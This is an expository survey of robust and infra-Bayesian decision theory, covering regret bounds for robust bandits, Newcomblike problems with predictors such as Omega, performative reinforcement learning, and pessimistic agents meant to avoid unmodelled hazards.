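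Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest *V_h* and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set, then repeats. If the hypothesis is right about that arm, the agent earns what it expected; otherwise, the outcomes help it narrow the set. Kosoy proves that the regret relative to *T* · *V_h* is at most of order √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall per round. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, which may be infinite.

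The proof assumes that a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis. It also assumes that each credal set contains all the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 100". The bound gets worse if the solutions to these equations only just touch the range of possible outcomes.

Replacing the equations with inequalities can make learning far slower. In one family of problems with *D*-dimensional arms, the credal sets approach half-spaces, the sets defined by a single linear inequality. Kosoy shows that any learner's regret can then be at least of order *T* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1). With *D* = 101, the average regret per round may fall only as *T* to the power −0.02, which is still 0.76 after a million rounds. This limitation is serious because much of what people know about a complicated world has the form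 "at least this much".

### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) drop the linear equations and ask which classes of hypotheses allow regret of order *T* to some power below 1. Their answer relies on a decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent could lose under hypotheses that its observations cannot easily rule out.

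Let *F* be the agent's current forecast, which predicts a distribution of outcomes for each arm, and let *F_r(x)* be the reward it predicts for arm *x*. The distance *D(x, h)* runs from the forecast for *x* to the nearest distribution in *h(x)*. The coefficient for *F* is

min over *p* of max over μ of E[*V_h* − *F_r(x)*], subject to E[*D(x, h)*²] ≤ ε².

The agent chooses probabilities *p* for the arms, and an opponent then chooses weights μ for the hypotheses, which may add up to less than one. The expectations are averages over both. The coefficient for the class is the largest value over all forecasts. If it is small, the agent can always choose probabilities that either earn nearly enough or give it information that separates the hypotheses.

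The hypothesis that an arm yields at least 0.7 on average allows forecasts of both 0.8 and 0.9, so it is at distance zero from each. If the arm actually yields 0.8, a forecaster could keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis, and the agent would keep overrating the arm. An ordinary forecaster cannot make this mistake for long, because each of its hypotheses specifies an exact average. Appel and Kosoy therefore design a forecaster that works like a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis and another who profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. The market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting and neither type of error can build up quickly.

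If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than *T*, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm achieves regret of order *T* to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The bounds are loose between these extremes. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as the square root of ε, the best possible regret is between order *T* to the power 1/2 and order *T* to the power 3/4, leaving aside the difficulty of forecasting.

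They also improve the bound for Kosoy's linear problems, where regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. For episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the dependence on the number of episodes *T* from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*. The proof for the episodic case uses hypotheses with inequalities, so inequalities don't always prevent fast learning.

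### An easier benchmark than hindsight

Like robust bandits, algorithms for adversarial bandits can learn without a correct model. They assume almost nothing about how rewards arise. Exp3, a standard example, chooses arms at random but gradually favours those that have given high rewards. Its regret is measured against the single arm that would have given the most reward if chosen in every round. For *A* arms and *T* rounds, this regret is of order √(*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

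The best arm in hindsight is at least as demanding a benchmark as the one for robust bandits. The arm with the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, *x*\*, would have earned at least *V_h* on average in every round, so the best arm in hindsight would have earned at least *T* · *V_h*. An agent that keeps up with the best arm in hindsight therefore also keeps up with *T* · *V_h*, but an agent that keeps up with *T* · *V_h* may still fall short of the best arm in hindsight. If everyone in the city happens to go to the beach every day, the even setting has no regret relative to *T* · *V_h*, but it causes 300 minutes of delay a day when favouring the beach road would have caused only 100.

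The robust guarantee therefore adds little to what Exp3 already provides when there are finitely many arms. Kosoy does prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of *T* when there is a clear gap between the hypotheses, but its coefficients can be very large. For a repeated game in which each player has 10 moves, one factor is over 200 billion.

The robust guarantee matters more when there are too many arms to learn about one at a time. Adversarial algorithms can handle infinitely many arms if, for example, each round's reward is a linear function of the arm. Traffic may not be this regular, because drivers may suddenly change route when a light gets slightly longer. A robust bandit allows such jumps as long as the *credal set* varies with the arm in a way the agent can learn. Appel and Kosoy cite reinforcement learning problems in which regret relative to the best policy in hindsight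 must grow exponentially with episode length, so the easier benchmark may be unavoidable in that setting.

More informative hypotheses also raise the easier benchmark. Several hypotheses can be true of the same world, and a learner with low regret under all of them earns, on average, nearly the highest *V_h* among the true ones. If the city has the hypothesis that everyone always goes to the beach, and this is true, the benchmark becomes 100 minutes a day and the city has to learn to favour the beach road.

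### A Bayesian with the wrong model

Suppose a Bayesian also manages the lights, and assumes that each trip has a fixed but unknown chance of being to the beach. It favours the road that it expects to be busier. If drivers respond by expecting crowds there and going to the other place, the Bayesian causes 500 minutes of delay every day, except when its forecast is exactly even. A robust learner's daily delay approaches 300 minutes.

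The Bayesian fails here because of its hypotheses. A Bayesian that learned the average delay of each setting separately would soon choose the even setting, and so would Exp3. A wrong model does not always do harm. If everyone goes to the beach for one day, the cinema for two, the beach for four and so on, the original Bayesian beats the even setting, averaging about 233 minutes by the end of a long run. But it has no guarantee that covers both patterns.

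Some results bound the regret of a learner with a wrong model. The bounds typically include a term proportional to *T* and to the distance between the true environment and the closest model. Appel and Kosoy object that most of these results cover only methods that estimate how good each action is without modelling the environment. The results also typically need an approximation that is accurate everywhere, whereas realistic ones often fail outside certain regions. Appel and Kosoy's own bound applies only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, in which case it has no term for the distance to the closest model, however complicated the adversary's behaviour.

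In principle, a Bayesian can match the best robust learner's guarantee too. With finitely many arms, outcomes and rounds, the minimax theorem implies that there is a prior over hypotheses and adversaries under which the robust learner's whole policy maximises expected reward. But this prior may change with the number of rounds, and the Bayesian may be indifferent between that policy and policies that lack the guarantee. The Bayesian would also need to assign probabilities to adversaries too complex for it to compute, the problem that led Kosoy to leave parts of the world unspecified.

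### What a computer can do

An algorithm with a good regret bound may still take too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an algorithm for one class of robust bandits that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this class, the possible arms form a ball in some number of dimensions, as do the possible outcomes, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome, and the set of solutions must not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. The algorithm's regret relative to *T* · *V_h* is of order √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

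A slower version of the method shows how it works. The agent starts with a small region of pairs of an arm and an average outcome that it treats as possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case within that region for a block of *n* rounds, or tries an arm for which the region contains no outcome. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the agent enlarges the region to include it. The agent therefore begins by assuming the adversary can do very little, and becomes more cautious only as it sees what the adversary does.

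Each enlargement increases the region's volume by a constant factor, so there are about log *n* of them, and each adds at most about *n* to the regret. In the other blocks, random noise in the average adds about √*n* per block, or *T*/√*n* in total. Choosing *n* near *T* to the power 2/3 balances these two terms and gives regret of that order. The faster version achieves regret of about √*T* by ending a block as soon as the outcomes stray far enough from the region. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and used language models to draft the detailed proofs, so independent checking is especially valuable.

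Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, or if the arms form a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. So even if an agent can write down hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, it may be unable to compute how to act on them.

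### The hot stove after the new bounds

David Matolcsi's hot-stove example predates these bounds. In it, bad news costs the agent 1 and touching the stove costs an extra 0.1. If the agent's hypothesis does not restrict the news, the benchmark is a loss of 1 per round. An agent that touches the stove only in the round after good news never loses more than this in total, so it has no regret relative to *T* · *V_h* and the new bounds do not rule out its behaviour.

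The regret bounds rule out touching the stove if the agent also has a true hypothesis about how often good news arrives. Suppose that good news arrives with probability one half in every round, whatever the agent does, and that one of the agent's hypotheses includes both this probability and the loss from touching the stove. The benchmark is now a loss of 0.5 per round. Touching the stove after good news adds an average of 0.05 per round, so the agent's regret would grow in proportion to *T*. Any learner that meets the bounds for this class of hypotheses must almost entirely stop touching the stove.

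The new bounds apply the same credal set separately in each round or episode. This avoids the trouble Matolcsi found with laws about an agent's whole life, but it means the bounds don't cover laws that connect one episode to the next. They also assume that the agent begins every episode with the same opportunities, so they don't cover an injury that permanently limits what it can do, though the agent can still learn from a burn that heals before the next episode.

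## When the environment reacts to the agent

The theorems showing that a Bayesian can copy a maxmin agent assume that the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world is true. This assumption holds for an urn that nobody can refill, but it fails if someone can predict the agent's choice and arrange the world accordingly.

### Omega's bets

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game against Omega, an imaginary being that is very good at predicting people. There are two yes-no questions, and the player considers all four combinations of true answers equally likely. Omega asks one of the questions. The player can answer yes or no, or refuse to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the true answers and foresees how the player would answer each question.

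Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question doesn't depend on how he will answer. He expects to gain ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = 0.05 dollars, so he bets. But if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one that he would get wrong. He would get both right only a quarter of the time, so his average gain is ¼ · 1.10 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

As long as Bob keeps his assumption, no other prior will make him refuse. The values of "yes" and "no" add up to 10 cents under any prior, as with the two bets on a coin of unknown bias, so one of them is always worth at least 5 cents. Bob can revise *p* after each loss, but Omega will foresee his new answers too.

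Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the four combinations of answers, but her credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question. The table gives the average payoff in dollars of several plans.

| Plan | Omega picks a question at random | Omega picks the worst question for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers to both questions | +0.05 | −0.475 |
| A fixed answer to one, refuse the other | +0.025 | −0.50 |
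| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Ingrid refuses both, which protects her from Omega but costs her 5 cents a round if Omega is picking at random.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls Omega's offers a Dutch book, which usually means a set of bets that guarantees a net loss (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Bob loses on average in a single round, but the loss isn't guaranteed, since he wins $1.10 a quarter of the time. Over 100 rounds he will almost certainly lose money, with an expected loss of $47.50 and a standard deviation of about $9.

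### A Bayesian who expects the trick

Bob could also protect himself by giving up his assumption. Suppose he gives probability *c* to Omega choosing the worst question for him, and otherwise thinks the choice is random. Betting is then worth 0.05 − 0.525*c*, so he refuses to bet if *c* is above 2/21 (about 9.5%).

Bob can also become suspicious through experience. A wrong answer has probability ¾ if Omega is hostile and ½ if it isn't, so each loss multiplies the odds of hostility by 1.5 and each win halves them. Twenty typical rounds, with 15 losses and 5 wins, cost him $9.50 and raise an initial suspicion of 1% to about 12%, which is enough to make him stop.

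This Bob only needs to believe that his way of answering affects which question he hears, which is sensible if he knows that Omega can predict him. The essay objects that he has to believe in an odd causal structure, but that would be true only if he thought that saying "yes" could change the correct answer. The stronger objection is that Omega may be too complex for Bob to model, whereas Ingrid's credal set leaves Omega's method open.

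### A coin that Omega cannot predict

If Ingrid owns a coin whose result Omega cannot foresee, she can also wait for the question, toss the coin, and answer yes on heads and no on tails. Her answer is correct half the time whichever question Omega asks, so she gains 5 cents a round on average under every distribution in her credal set. A maxmin agent prefers this to refusing.

Betting can pay even if the coin is imperfect. It still pays if Omega foresees the toss in less than about 9.5% of rounds, or if Omega knows only that the coin is slightly biased, with a chance of heads between about 45.3% and 54.7%. Ingrid's refusal therefore depends on both how she handles uncertainty and how well Omega can predict her. Kosoy and Appel do not assume that their agents have such a coin, so those agents would refuse to bet unless they had a hypothesis under which Omega could not foresee the toss.

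In ordinary problems, whatever his prior, a Bayesian never strictly prefers randomising to every fixed act, but against Omega he can. Every pair of fixed answers loses 47.5 cents on average, while choosing between "yes" and "no" with a private coin gains 5 cents. A Bayesian who understands that Omega can foresee his plan but not his coin therefore strictly prefers the coin to any fixed answers and to refusing. He makes the same choice as the maxmin agent without having to break a tie.

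### Paranoid Perry

Nate Soares describes a Bayesian, Paranoid Perry, who behaves like a maxmin agent in every decision because he believes the world reacts to his choices. Perry thinks that nature settles whatever is ambiguous after seeing his bet, and always against him. When he knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, he thinks it will be 0.4 if he bets on heads and 0.6 if he bets on tails. So he refuses each of the 50-cent coin bets alone but accepts the pair, as the maxmin agent does. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, he believes that nature can choose the mix of black and yellow balls after he bets but cannot influence the draw, so he prefers the two bets with known odds.

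This works for any credal set *C*. For each act *f*, let *q_f* be the distribution in *C* under which *f* does worst. Perry uses *q_f* as his probabilities if he chooses *f*, so his expected utility for *f* equals its lower expectation. He ranks acts exactly as the maxmin agent does in every problem, with the same utility function and the same general belief about nature.

Whether he does this with a "suitably chosen prior" is less clear. In Savage's theory, the probability of a state is the same whichever act the agent chooses, but Perry's probabilities change with the act. He can get around this by redefining the states. A state could be a rule for how the coin responds, such as "the chance of heads is 0.4 after a bet on heads and 0.6 after a bet on tails", instead of a single chance of heads. Perry then has an ordinary prior over rules that gives probability one to this hostile rule.

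However, the hostile rule depends on Perry's tastes, because the worst odds for him depend on what he values. If he came to prefer losing money, the rule would have to make his bets more likely to win. A Bayesian's beliefs about a coin should not depend on his own utility function in this way. Allowing any rule at all would also make the theory empty, just as letting utility vary freely with the act would. Perry's prior avoids this only because it limits nature to the distributions in *C* and has it choose the worst one for him. The prior therefore contains the credal set and the minimum, much as Cautious Caul's utility function does.

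Perry's belief is reasonable when he faces Omega, because Omega really does react to him. The belief is much harder to defend when the urn is sealed and he picks the winning colour himself. Since he is certain of it, no number of fair dealings would change his mind.

Perry also has to decide whether nature can respond to his final bet or only to his plan. If it can respond to the bet, tossing a coin to choose between heads and tails doesn't help him, and he refuses. If it can respond only to the plan, the toss gives him an even chance of winning, and he accepts. A maxmin agent faces the same question when it decides whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over its own coin toss.

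### Newcomb's problem

Perry sometimes refuses to bet on events that have already happened, so he has to explain how nature could still react to his choice. One of his suggestions is that somebody simulated him beforehand. That is also the premise of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out the two arguments that Nozick found in conflict. One is that an agent that takes only the opaque box will probably find the million, while an agent that takes both will probably find only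 the $1,000. The other is that the contents are already fixed, so whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone.

People disagree about whether anyone could face this choice. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that none of the real-life examples proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses how a predictor could become accurate enough, and concludes that people could plausibly face such a decision.

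If the states are "full" and "empty" and the choice cannot affect them, taking both boxes strictly dominates taking one. Pearce's lemma then implies that no prior justifies taking only one box. Worst-case caution doesn't justify it either, because the worst case is nothing for one box and $1,000 for two. Any agent that takes one box must therefore allow the contents to depend on its choice.

### An experiment with a known predictor

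Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a version with smaller prizes. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses a policy, which is a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor, with α = 1, predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, while a predictor with α = 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's expected reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 whenever it takes both boxes:

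*p*(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

This rises with *p* if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, as it should. With Nozick's original prizes, the switch would come at 0.5005.

Aryal and colleagues present this as a case where their agent outperforms agents that use classical decision theories. But they gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that it had nothing left to learn. Because the accuracy is known, there is also no ambiguity, so taking the minimum has no effect. A Bayesian that compared policies using the same formula would make the same choice at every accuracy. Their agent does better than one that treats the contents as fixed because it evaluates policies and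 lets the prediction depend on them.

Worst-case evaluation would matter if the accuracy were unknown. Suppose α could be anything from 0.5 to 1.

| Policy | Reward if α = 0.5 | Reward if α = 0.55 | Reward if α = 1 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 5 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Always take both | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The maxmin agent tosses the coin. A Bayesian looks only at the average accuracy under its prior, so it takes one box if that average is above 0.55 and both if it is below. It is willing to toss the coin only if the average is exactly 0.55, when it is indifferent between all policies. The same happened with Raiffa's coin and the unknown urn. If they knew that α was between 0.6 and 0.9, the maxmin agent and every Bayesian would take one box.

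### Plans that a Bayesian abandons

When the environment doesn't react to the agent, a Bayesian can plan ahead or choose as it goes and get the same result. When the environment contains a predictor, the two approaches can give different results. In counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy described in an interview with AXRP (2021), a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads.

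A policy of paying is worth ½ · $1,000,000 − ½ · $100 = $499,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A Bayesian that chooses a policy before the toss will plan to pay. But if it updates on heads and then compares the two acts, paying only loses $100, so it refuses. An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update keeps its plan and pays. A Bayesian that commits to its policy earns the same amount with a single prior.

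### How a minimum can lead to one box

Kosoy also derives one-boxing from worst-case evaluation itself. Hypotheses in reinforcement learning usually specify what the agent will observe after each action, so they cannot directly represent a prediction of the agent's policy. Kosoy uses a hypothesis in which Omega can predict anything, but the agent goes to a state of infinite utility if a test proves the prediction wrong. The agent's observations never contradict this hypothesis, because an accurate predictor never fails the test.

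A wrong prediction can then never be the worst case. With prizes of 1 and 10, the worst case is 10 for an agent that takes one box and 1 for an agent that takes both, so the maxmin agent takes one. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. Kosoy says that if the agent plays repeatedly and its prior includes this hypothesis, it will converge to the payoff of the best policy against a correct predictor. A Bayesian that compares policies and gives wrong predictions probability zero also takes one box. The minimum is useful here because it lets the agent rule out wrong predictions using ordinary hypotheses about actions and observations.

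The method fails when nothing tests the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Omega could wrongly predict that the agent would take both, and leave the second box empty. The agent then never sees a full box and can't prove Omega wrong, so planning to take one box doesn't improve its worst case. Kosoy and Appel's theory therefore requires pseudo-causality, their term for the condition that what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero.

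A little noise removes the difficulty. If the box is sometimes full whatever Omega predicts, the agent has some chance of falsifying a wrong prediction. Wrong predictions then count as infinitely good again, so they are never the worst case. Occasionally acting at random has a similar effect, though the agent loses a little reward. Kosoy considers these solutions somewhat hacky, but she notes that learning agents often need random exploration anyway.

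### Learners that take both boxes

Standard learning methods have trouble in these environments. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In one of its examples, cautious driving may look best when a self-driving car tries it on random days, but once other drivers know that the car is always cautious, they cut in front of it.

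In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p*, where *p* is the learner's own probability of taking one box. Taking one box earns 10*p* on average, and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. The learner's data will therefore show taking both boxes earning 5 more on average, whatever its current policy. But the policy itself earns 5 + 5*p* on average, so a learner that follows its data ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

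Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores enough and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action it takes is the best one given that policy. Of the two choices, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. They point out that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the *action* and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Those versions are ordinary decision processes, in which each action has a fixed average reward, so a value-based learner finds that one-boxing earns a higher average reward if the predictor is accurate enough. As with Omega and the private coin, the outcome depends on what the predictor can foresee.

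Ratifiability can also produce worst-case caution. Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the learner's policy and plays best responses to it, only a maxmin policy can be ratifiable. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some value-based learners learn to choose each move a third of the time. The opponent's reactions push them to this maxmin policy, even though they have no credal set and take no minimum.

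Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities by flipping a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-rated action can't converge to this policy, so the city it rates highest keeps changing.

### Stable policies and good policies

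Later work has mostly been called performative reinforcement learning, which studies agents whose policies change the environment they learn from. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one in the environment it produces. This condition resembles ratifiability and has the same weakness, which is that a policy can meet it and still earn less than another policy would. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes both boxes finds the opaque box empty, and taking both is the best response to an empty box.

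In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) look for the policy that earns the most after the environment has reacted to it. Their algorithm compares the rewards of slightly different policies, letting the environment respond to each. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, such comparisons would show that reward rises with *p*. Chen and Huang prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, the first such result for performative reinforcement learning. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to small changes in policy, and that a term rewarding randomness in the policy be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

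*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines what a learner can achieve without assuming that the environment responds smoothly to its policy. The learner draws a policy at random before each episode, and the environment reacts to that policy. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the resulting environments, assuming they did not react to the change. Local stability is weaker and considers only the gains from small changes. Mandal gives an algorithm whose shortfall from local stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, however abruptly the environment reacts. Global stability is harder to achieve, and in one of Mandal's examples every mixture of policies falls short of it by at least a fixed amount.

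Mandal's learner can't use its random draw the way Ingrid uses her coin, because the environment sees which policy the learner has drawn. Neither kind of stability guarantees a high reward, since an agent that always takes both boxes satisfies both conditions exactly.

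## Whether the caution covers hazards nobody modelled

An agent can prepare for a predictor such as Omega only if one of its hypotheses allows for predictors. Worst-case caution appeals to people partly because they hope it will also protect an agent from dangers that neither the agent nor its designers thought of. The evidence so far consists of small simulations and theorems about idealised agents.

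### A trap on the better arm

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a trap that occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent considers the two arrangements of the arms equally likely, but it assigns no probability to whether the world is risky and plans for the worst case instead. The Bayesian agents use the same hypotheses and add a prior probability of risk. The table shows the infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesians, which always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. The catastrophe rate is the share of runs in which the trap went off, and regret is measured against an agent that knows the true world.

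| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | Regret at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risk | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risk | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risk | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

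In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the Bayesian with the right prior and far better than the one with the wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesians that explore by Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still set off the trap in 64.5% of runs.

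The regrets show how wrong a Bayesian's prior has to be before it falls into the trap. If the trap goes off with probability *c*, each pull of the better arm in a risky world adds 0.3 − (0.7 − 1000*c*) to the expected regret. The median regret of 9.6 matches one such pull, so *c* is 0.01. A regret of 960 matches 100 pulls, the length of a run.

Let ρ be the Bayesian's probability that the world is risky. Once the Bayesian knows which arm is better, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10ρ and the other is worth 0.3, so it avoids the trap whenever ρ is above 4%. A Bayesian that gave risk a probability of 10% would be badly wrong in these worlds but would still behave cautiously. The threshold rises to about 6% for a Bayesian that plans the whole run, because it can plan to stop after the first catastrophe.

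The threshold also falls as the hazard gets worse. If the trap caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, a Bayesian would avoid it at any ρ above about 0.004, so even the Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 would avoid it. The simulated hazard was therefore serious, but still mild enough for a Bayesian with a low estimate of the risk to accept.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up nearly all the extra reward from the better arm. Its regret of 39.6 comes from pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It hardly ever pulls the better arm, so it gathers almost no evidence that the arm is safe. A Bayesian that pulls the better arm until the trap goes off loses about 600 on average in a risky world, but only one world in a hundred is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore gives up about 39 in reward per run to avoid an average loss of about 6.

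The designers had put the trap among the agents' hypotheses, so these results show that an agent can avoid a known hazard without estimating its probability, but not that it can avoid an unknown one. If the designers had left out the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's worst case would not have included the trap, and the agent would have pulled the better arm. When the trap went off, all its hypotheses would have given that outcome a probability of zero, so neither it nor a Bayesian with the same hypotheses could have used its update rule to learn from the loss.

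### Intervals without a prior

Another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments removes the traps and leaves only unknown odds. The first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process can change both chances every round. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm because its lowest possible average reward is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

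Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesians that are certain of one corner of this range. A Bayesian that is certain the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm. If the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round relative to the better arm. By the same measure, the infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per round.

But of the four corners, only that one favours the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm, because it would expect 0.6 from that arm and 0.5 from the first. They argue that a Bayesian needs a prior before it can choose, and that the intervals don't supply one. The experiment doesn't show that a sensible prior leads to a worse choice.

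The maxmin choice also does not minimise the largest regret. Suppose the environment sets the chances before the agent tosses a private, weighted coin to choose an arm. If the agent pulls the first arm 3/8 of the time, its largest expected regret is 0.1875 per round, compared with 0.3 for the maxmin choice, but the average reward it can guarantee falls from 0.4 to 0.3625. The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps pulling the second arm however often the first one gives a reward. This makes sense if a hostile process may be baiting the first arm, but the agent would do the same if nothing hostile were involved.

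### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took a more direct approach to unlisted hazards. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to decide which models of the world to take seriously, and then prepares for the worst of them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

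1. It updates its probabilities for a list of world-models and for a list of models of how the mentor behaves. Both lists may be infinite.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models, where value is the expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1.
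4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same position, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action is at least

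1 − (1 − β) / (*c_E* · *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model and *c_E* depends on the event.

The proof pairs the true world-model with a second model that makes the same predictions until *E* happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction *c_E* of the true model's. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the agent keeps the second model if β is high enough. Any policy that would now cause *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or, if every policy scores zero, asks the mentor.

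The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and the twin is a thousandth as probable, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, which would raise the true model's probability. If that probability reached one half, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

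Nobody has to tell this agent what *E* is or that it is bad, but the agent's list of world-models must contain the twin for *E*. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model up to some level of computational difficulty. In that sense, the agent has modelled the hazard even though its designers have not.

A Bayesian with the same list would also include the twin, but would weigh it against others, such as a twin in which *E* leads to the highest possible reward forever. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5. If the good and bad twins are equally probable, *E* is also worth 0.5 on average across the two, so they give the Bayesian no reason to avoid it. The pessimistic agent considers only the worse twin. A Bayesian could also avoid *E* if it had a pessimistic prior that gave the bad twins much more weight than the good ones.

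### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires the true world to be on the agent's list, the assumption that Kosoy and Appel say no realistic agent can satisfy. Cohen and Hutter note that a list of all computable world-models would make the assumption harmless, but no agent could do the calculations with it. They present their agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. The theorem also requires that *E* be easy enough to recognise from the agent's history and its next action, and that real rewards never fall to zero.

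No single β below 1 covers every event either. The probabilities of the twins for infinitely many events must sum to at most one, so some twins have tiny probabilities and fall outside the set. The simplest events get the most protection, whether or not they are the most dangerous. Raising β makes the agent avoid more disasters, but also more harmless novelties, such as writing a sentence that nobody has written before, because these can be unprecedented events too.

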